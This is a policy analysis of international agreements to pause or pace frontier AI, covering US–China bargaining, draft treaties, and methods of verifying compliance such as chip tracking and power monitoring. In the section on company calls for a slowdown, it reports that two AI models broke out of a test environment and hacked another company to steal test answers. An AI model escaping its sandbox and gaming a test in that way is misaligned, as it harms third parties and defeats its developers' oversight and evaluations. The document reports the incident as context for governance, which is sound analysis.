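The same limits affect states differently when some start out ahead. Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones, and the MIRI draft would make it hard for them to catch up. It restricts research into better AI chips, lets the council cap yearly chip production, and requires the council to agree unanimously before chipmaking machines are transferred. Because the United States and China are the council's first two members, China would need American consent to buy the Dutch lithography machines it lacks, and it could not freely develop its own. When the halt ended, the United States would restart with most of the world's chips.

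Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement has to accommodate the strategic interests of both the United States and China. Their draft gives each country a veto over the council's decisions and the right to check compliance independently. They also list giving up America's technological lead as a drawback. Both governments could reasonably feel they were losing, since the United States would give up the chance to make its lead decisive and China the chance to close it. But the lead would matter less under an agreement, because a three-month advantage in today's models matters much less than the same advantage in an intelligence explosion.

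Plan A takes the opposite approach to relative position. Its central term, as quoted in *total research transparency would be nice*, is that the parties would "let each other see all the AI research". Chinese companies would have the time and knowledge to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the concessions most likely to attract Beijing are also the most likely to make Washington reject the deal. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment.

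Friedman is right that good inspections can't settle who comes out ahead, but a bargain is still possible because each government only has to prefer the deal to a race. In the example above (W = 1, C = 2), two equal states get 0.125 each by racing, while under a joint pause their expected payoffs add up to 1. Both would do better than in a race under any split that gave each of them between 12.5 and 87.5 per cent of the chance of eventually winning. If they thought a catastrophe would mean losing only the prize (C = 0), the range would shrink to between 42.5 and 57.5 per cent. Governments that take the danger lightly will therefore have little room to bargain. Since nobody can measure these chances, each side may also suspect that the other is getting the larger share.

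Belfield would leave the United States in the lead, and he puts agreements with adversaries last. The fourth institution he proposes is a joint project in which America, its allies and private companies would train frontier models. He thinks this would be more legitimate and less adversarial than a project run by a single state or a technology giant. America's allies might agree, but the joint project would give China good reason to continue its own.

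The leading state may refuse even a mild agreement. Daley considers a deal that only requires each side to announce its large training runs in advance. He observes that a state that expected its lead to become decisive would have no incentive to join, since the announcement would help its rival respond.

### Sharing the benefits

States that join a halt lose part of the technology's absolute value even if nobody cheats. To limit this loss, the MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models and allow the treaty's technical body to exempt training for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the cap. But the treaty restricts general models, which do much of the work people hope for from AI, as with the discoveries in cryptography. An exemption wide enough to include them would allow much of what the treaty is meant to stop.

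Scher and colleagues accept this loss. They argue that no government would tolerate a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from anything else, and that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against far smaller dangers. This is a good answer for anyone who believes the 10 per cent figure. A government that put the chance at one in a thousand would have to weigh that risk against the lives of people who would die before a delayed cure arrived.

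Plan A would give up much less than a halt. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote to the scenario in which world output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months. A "Citizen's Dividend" would make the average person about 200 times richer. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Few people could complain of lost growth under a slowdown like this. But these numbers come from the AI Futures Project's own economic model, and they require AI far more capable than today's, which brings back much of the danger that a halt would avoid.

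Sharing also weakens the motive to race, because it gives the loser more and so lowers W. The international agency Belfield proposes would monitor safeguards and spread access to AI and its benefits. Rivals have little reason to trust a promise to share later if the state making it may by then be strong enough to break it. They can more easily trust benefits that arrive every year, such as chips and access to models, and the agency can withdraw these from a member that cheats.

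### When a pause starts and when it ends

Scher and colleagues would start the agreement as soon as governments were willing. Nobody can predict how large a training run has to be before it produces a dangerous model, so a government that waits for a clear warning may stop too late. Once a dangerous model existed, members would have to control who ran it as well as who trained one. Delay also allows more chips to spread and gives states time to build secret data centres. But starting early means giving up more benefits, at a time when fewer people see the need.

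Plan A has more than one pause. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes a temporary stop to all new training while governments negotiate, after which development would speed up again under supervision. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) puts the next pause in the mid-2030s, when models would match human geniuses, to allow time for research on making AI follow human intentions.

Lifland and colleagues also consider a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might forbid any company to run more than a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month. This would give companies a reason to choose safer methods, even inefficient ones. A single company that stayed at the limit would still have about an 11 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe within a year, and 45 per cent within five years. The estimates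 would depend on judgement, and Lifland and colleagues warn that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

Plan A and MIRI disagree about how long a halt should last. *A short summary of AI 2040* rejects a permanent halt because it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps at a worse moment, and because a secret project would be more likely to succeed the longer the halt lasted. Plan A assumes that governments have about ten years before some computing power becomes impossible to track. Scher and colleagues reply that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short.

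Much of this disagreement is about whether a ban on research would work. If training methods kept improving threefold each year, the compute needed for a given model would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, and limits on data centres would no longer matter. If a ban slowed the improvement to 10 per cent a year, the factor would be only 2.6. A long halt therefore needs an effective research ban, and it is far from clear that anyone could enforce one.

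The way a halt is due to end can also undermine it from the start. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known last day gives states a reason to break the halt early. The MIRI draft avoids this by having no end date. The draft suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment research has a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. But changing the treaty requires both Washington and Beijing to agree, so either could prolong the halt just because it was behind in AI.

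Plan A has the opposite problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that it is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how to make computing visible but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says he doesn't want a single global regulator. Open research would give both governments the same evidence, which should prevent some disputes, but they could still interpret it differently if one was impatient to continue.

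### How a party leaves

The MIRI draft lets a state leave with a year's notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a formula from older arms treaties. During that year, the state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This is meant to lengthen the state's breakout time, the time it would need to reach the forbidden capability. A state that kept its data centres could start a forbidden training run on the day it left.

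Neither the United States nor China is likely to surrender its data centres to a council on which the other has a veto. A government that leaves the agreement because it fears for its survival is the least likely to disarm when it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite sanctions. They mention stronger options that don't depend on the leaver's goodwill, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's chips, or data centres in third countries. Plan A similarly puts each side's newest computers where the other can reach them. These arrangements would make leaving less attractive, but would also let each side blackmail the other in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

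### Who would hold the power

An agreement strict enough to stop superintelligence would give governments a great deal of control over computing and research. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the central data centres, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers that their treaty requires. They answer that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive if the alternative is a race that somebody wins, but less so if AI progress would have stalled anyway, because the surveillance would then have achieved little.

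Plan A tries to avoid the problem by spreading power across companies and countries, Axios reported. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that this would last, arguing that an American government that believed in superintelligence enough to make a deal with China would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. Belfield's joint project instead openly concentrates frontier training, and relies on the number of governments involved to keep any one of them from misusing it.

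A more modest agreement would need much less of this machinery. Scher and colleagues describe early stages in which the United States and China would set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential lists of their most dangerous systems each year, and warn each other before the largest training runs. Neither side would risk much by trying this, because neither would have to give up chips or research. But these steps would not require either side to slow down, so they could continue racing as fast as before, only better informed about the race.

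## How compliance could be checked and enforced

A limit on frontier AI gives a state little protection if a rival can break it undetected. Inspection is the obvious remedy, but states in earlier arms races seldom used it, although they could have. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is that inspectors would learn about more than compliance.

### Why states refuse inspectors

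In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating isn't worth trying. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the other side would do better to attack or rearm than to keep the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two states keep arming, even though both would gain by stopping.

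Iraq had suspended its work on weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other states were never sure that Iraq had disarmed, and their uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections.

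The transparency requirement can be written as a formula. Suppose a state that cheats has a probability λ of finishing its weapon in a given period, and its rival has a probability τ of catching it if it hasn't finished. Let S be the total that both sides save by having a deal, and G the amount the cheat gains by finishing instead of being punished. Leaving out the cost of the weapon and the discounting of future payoffs, a deal can hold only if:

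(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG

The left side is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that the cheat loses it. If G is ten times S and λ is 2 per cent, τ has to be at least 18 per cent. If the cheat can work twice as fast, raising λ to 4 per cent, τ has to be at least 38 per cent. Compliance may be hard to enforce for frontier AI, since a decisive advantage would make G very large and automated research would raise λ.

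Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, two rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This is because they could agree to as much inspection as they needed.

So a great deal depends on what else an inspector would see in a data centre. Revealing the number of chips would be fairly harmless, and outsiders can already estimate it from satellite images. The computations running on them are much more sensitive. An inspector who could read everything on the machines would see the company's training methods, its customers' data and perhaps some work for the intelligence services. Unlike an inspector at a missile silo, who can't take the missile, this inspector could also leave with a copy of the model's weights that works as well as the original.

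States may be able to avoid this problem by checking less. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that an outsider can check. For example, inspectors would have to look at almost everything a company does to check a promise to develop AI responsibly, but they could use a few instruments to check a claim that no models were trained in a certain building in March.

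Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to verification that can support one another. Broadly, oversight-based verification relies on people with access to a site, proof-based verification on technical evidence about a computation, and infrastructure-based verification on the hardware itself. Shih and colleagues say the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

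### Finding the chips

Checks could start with chip records, because so few factories make advanced chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. This looks technically possible today, but it would require China to open its own chip factories to inspectors too.

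Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to an owner. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. Sales records also show who owns a chip but not where it is. Epoch AI has located the sites that house about 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large sites.

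Satellites can find large data centres without the host government's consent. A site with 10,000 H100 chips produces about 10 megawatts of heat, and its cooling towers stand out next to a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

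A government could also disguise the cooling or put the site underground. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one near the upper end would be hard to hide.

**Power monitoring** can detect much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers a set of 16 H100s, the most the MIRI draft treaty would leave unmonitored. With cooling, the set draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Few businesses have such a steady load. Of 796 fairly large buildings with measured electricity use, only six had loads as steady as that of a set of AI chips would be. Electricity companies have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from different points on its network to locate cannabis growers who were stealing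 power, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

A careful cheat would put the chips behind the meter of a factory that already used far more electricity than they did. Power readings alone would not reveal them, so inspectors would have to visit sites likely to be hiding them. Parshall finds that in many scenarios this would take about as many visits as American workplace-safety inspectors already make, roughly 30,000 a year.

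Splitting a project into small pieces makes each piece harder to detect but gives inspectors more pieces to find. Suppose a developer hid 20,000 chips in 1,250 sets of 16. About 943,000 American commercial buildings have an average power draw greater than that of one such set. If the sets were spread among these buildings, inspectors who visited 2,300 of the buildings at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of coming across at least one set.

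Power monitoring requires the electricity companies' cooperation, so it is much better at catching a private developer hiding from its own government than a government hiding from a rival. A government could falsify the records or generate its own electricity off the grid, a possibility that Parshall leaves for later work.

### Checking what known chips are doing

The easiest thing for inspectors to check is whether machines are switched off. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues provides for continuous on-site checks and requires data centres to turn off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a blogger who describes himself as a non-expert concludes that better verification tools are not ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and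 relying on inspectors and satellites.

Pausing that way would disrupt services for hundreds of millions of users, because those services run in the same data centres. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors who worked alongside the staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. This is plausible for a run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but Coe and Vaynman expect rivals to refuse this kind of access.

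**Sensors outside the chips** could show what kind of work a machine is doing without reading its data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil to measure the current flowing to a chip. He fitted a statistical model to the current the chip drew when it was idle or running a finished model (inference), then looked for departures from that pattern. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short recordings of training, including training he had disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training he hid among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

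The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. A more serious problem is that the method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly ran training while inspectors made that recording, the monitor could miss later training and give no sign that anything was wrong.

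*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a cheaper version that needs only a fast power meter for a facility. The method divides the readings into five-minute windows and flags those that look like training. Some disguises make training hard to spot in any one window, but even the hardest cases were flagged at several times the 1 per cent rate for a site that did no training. If a site hiding its training were flagged in 3 per cent of windows, it would raise about 60 flags in a week of 2,016 windows, compared with about 20 for an honest site. The disguises that work best also slow the training down or make it less efficient. These are good results for a young field, but neither method has been tested against a government's best engineers.

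Inspectors could also **rerun some of the work** a data centre declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes secure machines that repeat samples of this work and compare the results. Power meters would then show whether the chips had also done undeclared work. Each government would have to believe that the other couldn't tamper with these machines or use them to steal secrets.

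**Cryptographic proofs** might reduce the need for such trust. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method by which a company commits to a particular model and then proves that this model produced a given response. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong Ting similarly writes that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

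If that worked for whole data centres, it would come close to the ideal case in Coe and Vaynman's model, where inspectors learn only whether the other side has complied. But a proof covers only the work an operator declares, not what other chips are doing, so inspectors would still have to account for all the chips.

The checks needed also depend on what the agreement allows. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking inference, to confirm that chips run only permitted models, and checking that training stays within agreed limits. The inference check is probably easier, and it would be enough for a complete pause on training. A pacing agreement lets training continue at a limited rate, so it needs the harder check. Lui warns against putting all or most of the effort into verifying inference.

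**Devices built into chips** could keep a secure log of what each chip has done, report its location, or stop it working unless an inspector renewed its licence. Some of the necessary security features already exist, but older chips may lack them. China and the United States would also each have reason to distrust a chip from the other country that reported on its owner. Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries might research verification tools that both could trust.

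The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Leading figures from all the major AI developers called for such an effort in July 2026, when they asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

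### Whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project can reveal things that no instrument would detect, such as an order to falsify power records or forbidden research on better algorithms. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think governments could set up a whistleblower programme in less than a year. It would guarantee informants asylum and ways to make contact that even intense state surveillance could not block.

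The chance that somebody exposes a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 500 people work on it and each has a one in 5,000 chance of exposing it in a given month, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent. With 50 people, it is about 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a government that threatened its scientists' families could make the real chances much lower.

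Automation would weaken this method further, because a laboratory whose AI systems did most of the research would need fewer people. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors access to the activity logs of AI systems that help to develop chips or algorithms. But that would work only in laboratories that inspectors already knew about.

### Breakout time

A longer breakout time gives the other side more chances to notice cheating. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s running constantly could complete a training run of 10^27 operations, a thousand times the MIRI cap, in two years. At the same efficiency, 40,000 chips would need one year and 80,000 would need six months.

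Suppose a secret project has a 10 per cent chance of discovery each month. If it needs n months, the chance of discovery before it finishes is 1 − 0.9^n:

| Hidden chips | Months needed | Discovered before it finishes | Discovered at least three months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 6 | 47% | 27% |
| 40,000 | 12 | 72% | 61% |
| 20,000 | 24 | 92% | 89% |

If the other side needs three months to confirm the discovery, consult its allies and respond, the last column applies, and a six-month project would succeed nearly three times out of four. The table probably understates the largest project's monthly chance of discovery, since 80,000 chips are easier to find than 20,000.

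A project that secretly breaks a treaty gains little by working more slowly so that it can stay small. Parshall assumes that even under a strict treaty, better hardware, better methods and higher spending would together increase what such a project could do by more than 60 per cent a year. A training run lasting much more than two years would therefore be overtaken by one that started later with better tools.

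Better algorithms shorten breakout time because the same chips can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project with 20,000 chips that starts a year later needs eight months instead of 24, and its chance of discovery drops from 92 to 57 per cent. If it starts two years later, it needs less than three months and the chance is 24 per cent. A project that starts a year later could instead still take 24 months but use fewer than 7,000 chips, too few for satellites to find the site reliably. If a ban on research held the improvement to 10 per cent a year, a project with 20,000 chips that started a year later would still need about 22 months.

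The formula also treats each month as an independent chance of discovery, but a site that is well hidden in January will probably still be well hidden in February. Suppose half of all secret projects have a 2 per cent chance of discovery each month and the other half have an 18 per cent chance. The average in the first month is still 10 per cent, but over 24 months inspectors would find only 69 per cent of the projects instead of 92 per cent. Most of those still undiscovered after a year would be the well-hidden ones, so a long period without a discovery is weaker evidence of compliance than the formula implies. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for more than fifteen years before a defector described it, which would have been almost impossible if the programme had faced a 10 per cent chance of discovery every month.

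Inspectors' chance of detecting a secret AI project can also rise from month to month. A project hires more people as it grows, and an unhappy employee may take years to decide to leave. One defector can expose several sites at once.

On this evidence, governments could check a halt to the largest training runs with existing methods, provided that they opened their data centres to inspectors or shut them down. They could not yet check a finer limit on training with much confidence, or be sure that a determined state had not hidden tens of thousands of chips. Premise 4's claim about checking is therefore too strong if applied to every agreement, but it is a serious objection to one that must last for decades while algorithms improve.

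### Acting on a discovery

The risk of being caught deters a state from cheating only if it expects others to respond. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the agreement (NIPP, 2026). A better reason for governments to hesitate is that an apparent violation may be a false alarm.

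Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has a secret project, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if it existed and 5 per cent of the time if it did not. After an alarm, the chance that the project was real would be about 49 per cent. That would justify demanding an inspection, but hardly an attack. It would help if the two governments had a reliable way to ask each other questions. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The system would not provide for inspections, but officials who used it for accidents might also use it to ask about suspected breaches.

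**Resuming development** is the simplest penalty, since the injured state needs nobody's permission. It works best when the breach is small and discovered early. If the cheat has hidden its progress for long enough, the injured state may restart too far behind to catch up. Keeping idle data centres ready lets the injured state restart quickly, but it also shortens the cheat's breakout time.

A state that greatly fears losing control of AI may not be able to make its threat to resume development believable. In the worked example, a state that feared catastrophe enough did better by pausing even when its rival raced, so a rival that knew this would not expect it to resume.

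**Trade penalties** don't add to the danger in this way, but they are slow. Cutting off chip supplies, or the wider throttling of China's AI industry that Salib and Goldstein propose as a threat, would hardly affect a six-month project that already had its chips. Such penalties would work better earlier, for example against a state that turned inspectors away while it was still years from the forbidden capability. Even then, they may only pause a programme. Iraq suspended its weapons programmes under sanctions but planned to restart them once the sanctions ended.

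### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a penalty that needs no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to dominating the others with AI, or to losing control of it, a rival would disable its project. The rival would begin by spying, and might then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not make the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are easy to damage and hard to protect.

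Mueller and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, soon challenged the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, at a project that has not yet hurt anyone, and risk retaliation from a nuclear-armed rival.

States would also have difficulty knowing when to strike. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that states cannot observe each other's AI progress well enough for this kind of deterrence. They might overlook a breakthrough that needed little compute, or attack over one that had not happened. Frontier AI also has no obvious equivalent of a missile launch, since models improve gradually.

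*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of this. It recommends that states make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow more transparency between rivals. Answering critics later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence can work without perfect information or perfectly clear red lines, as it did in the cold war.

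The worked example gives them some support. With a winner's advantage (W) of 1 and a catastrophe cost (C) of 2, a state would keep to a joint pause if breaking it carried a one in four chance that sabotage would ruin its project and hand victory to its rival. But this leaves out the risk to the saboteur. If an attack might start a war, the rival may not carry it out, and a state that expects the rival to hold back will not be deterred. Covert sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war, so the threat of it is more believable. It may also do less damage, because engineers can repair a spoiled training run or restart it from a saved copy.

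Coe and Vaynman see a danger that inspections under a treaty might help a rival plan an attack. Under MAIM, however, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect some exposure to attack to deter each side, so inspectors who knew where every data centre was would make deterrence stronger. A state that was worse at cyberattacks than its rival would be unlikely to accept that exposure. It might bury or scatter its data centres instead, and the fear of sabotage would then produce more of the hidden sites that are hardest for satellites and inspectors to find.

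## Whether governments and companies act as the argument predicts

Inspections and penalties are only worth designing if somebody might agree to hold back, and the events of 2026 give some idea of who would. The inevitability argument predicts that no company or state able to build frontier AI will slow down alone if it would lose much by doing so, that anyone who calls for restraint will make it conditional on rivals joining in, and that governments will reject limits that would bind them.

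Conditional support for a pause is poor evidence of which game the actors are in, because players in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game would offer it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers a joint pause to a joint race, so it can sincerely recommend a pause and still cheat once it has one. In a trust game, too, a state may recommend a pause it doesn't intend to keep. In the worked example with a winner's advantage (W) of 1 and a loss from catastrophe (C) of 6, a state that has already decided to race gets 0.3 if its rival pauses and −0.475 if its rival races, so it gains by talking the rival into pausing. The sacrifices an actor has made are therefore a better guide to its intentions than its recommendations.

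### What the companies asked for

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company said its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without much human oversight.

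OpenAI followed the next week. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted an international organisation that could take "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed". Yet OpenAI was building the technology most likely to need slowing. In the same post, Altman and Pachocki described an automated AI researcher as one of the company's main goals, and thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.

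In July the company disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement, Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to pace automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their reason was that society might need to buy time, but every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

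Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reports that the letter had 1,224 signatures by the following day and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. A count he quotes found 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8 per cent of employees), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (1.9 per cent), based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Senior people were more willing to sign than these percentages suggest. Pachocki signed, as did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Mowshowitz found only SpaceX conspicuously missing, which matters because it owns the world's largest AI data centre.

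Signing did not do employees much harm, but some seem to have thought it might. When the list of signatories appeared, 267 of the 1,134 were anonymous, according to a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

The signatories also meant different things by it, as The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out. Among the OpenAI staff whom Mowshowitz quotes, Dean Ball does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, Micah Carroll thinks the world may urgently need one or even an indefinite ban, and a colleague who signed as viemccoy is against stopping. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the text was still "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and right, since a blunter text would have lost signatures. He may well be correct, but because the text is vague, nobody can infer from the 1,224 names how many signatories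 would accept a particular limit on their own company.

Axios calls the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone may be safer slowing down together but any company that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits a trust game equally well. In a trust game, a company would slow down if it could see its rivals doing the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would press ahead anyway. Axios doesn't say which the companies would do. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that the companies want government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Verification would be enough in a trust game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the companies would also need the rules enforced.

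Altman told reporters in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest", and Amodei called for it again in September, so the heads of two rival companies agreed in principle. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, another signatory, suggested starting with more openness at home about training, internal use of models and the speed of progress. A company could do that now without waiting for China, and rivals would learn more about its intentions from that than from another joint statement.

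### What OpenAI's pauses cost

Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The company paused some of its work again in August and September. None of these pauses depended on rivals stopping too, so the simplest form of the prediction, that no leading developer will ever stop alone, is wrong.

A weaker form of the argument survives, because companies probably lost much less by pausing than they would in a long slowdown. A company that stops training can keep selling its existing models. After the July breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the more capable of the two models involved, but it described that model as a research prototype it had never meant to release. If a company led by three months and its follower kept working at full speed, a two-week pause would lose about 15 per cent of that lead. A company can bear that once or twice, but six or seven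 such pauses would lose nearly all of it. OpenAI's American rivals may be much less than three months behind, in which case even two weeks could matter.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A developer whose models break into other companies faces lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps new laws, and it suffers most of these consequences itself. In the terms of the worked example, pausing to repair its own security can be a company's best choice whatever its rivals do. Pausing for everyone else's benefit is harder. Altman raised that possibility on a podcast, saying that developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". A company that did this alone would bear all the losses, and its rivals would share the benefit. None of OpenAI's pauses is clear evidence that it would pause under those conditions.

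Promises to stop at a fixed point are not very reliable either, because a company that decides for itself when its promise applies can be sincere and still find reasons to continue. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the breach might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the breach crossed that threshold.

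### Does slowing protect the companies already in front?

Critics of the pacing statement accused its supporters of wanting regulatory capture, meaning rules that a company shapes to keep out competitors. O'Callahan, who signed the statement, answers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knows is sincere. He suspects that critics find ulterior motives less disturbing than the idea that the signatories mean it.

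He is probably right about his colleagues, but a rule can protect large companies even if everybody who asked for it was sincerely frightened of AI. A compliance bill of $50 million a year would barely affect a company with billions in revenue, but it may close a start-up. A joint slowdown would also let developers earn money from each model for longer before paying for its replacement. Largely for this reason, competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust problems when he signed.

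Some legislators want AI companies to act without waiting for government help. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly website, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a pacing framework at once, by mutual agreement. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

Which companies gain from a limit depends on what it restricts. A cap on the most advanced training runs binds the leaders first and lets followers catch up, so a leader that cared only about market share would have little reason to want one. A licence that every newcomer must obtain protects the leaders. The signatories included John Schulman, chief scientist of the much smaller Thinking Machines, so support was not confined to the largest companies. But the statement didn't specify any limit, and the charge of self-interest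 will be easier to judge when the companies back a specific numerical limit.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

To prepare for Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan the weekend before and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks did not cover chip export controls, the subject on which China had most to gain.

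Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results. Item seven sets up an AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. The White House text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, is almost the same but uses "SI" wherever the Chinese text uses "AI". President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, does not mean that they are about AI far beyond human ability.

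Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to adopt the new term "super intelligence". The Chinese list doesn't use it. This discrepancy is small, but a treaty to limit training would depend on far more difficult definitions. Berkowitz also notes that nobody has explained what would count as an incident or what each government would have to report.

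Neither text restricts what either country may build. At the same summit, the two leaders endorsed an arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, although officials still had to finalise it. The two governments can therefore negotiate mutual concessions with specific figures, but they had not done so on AI.

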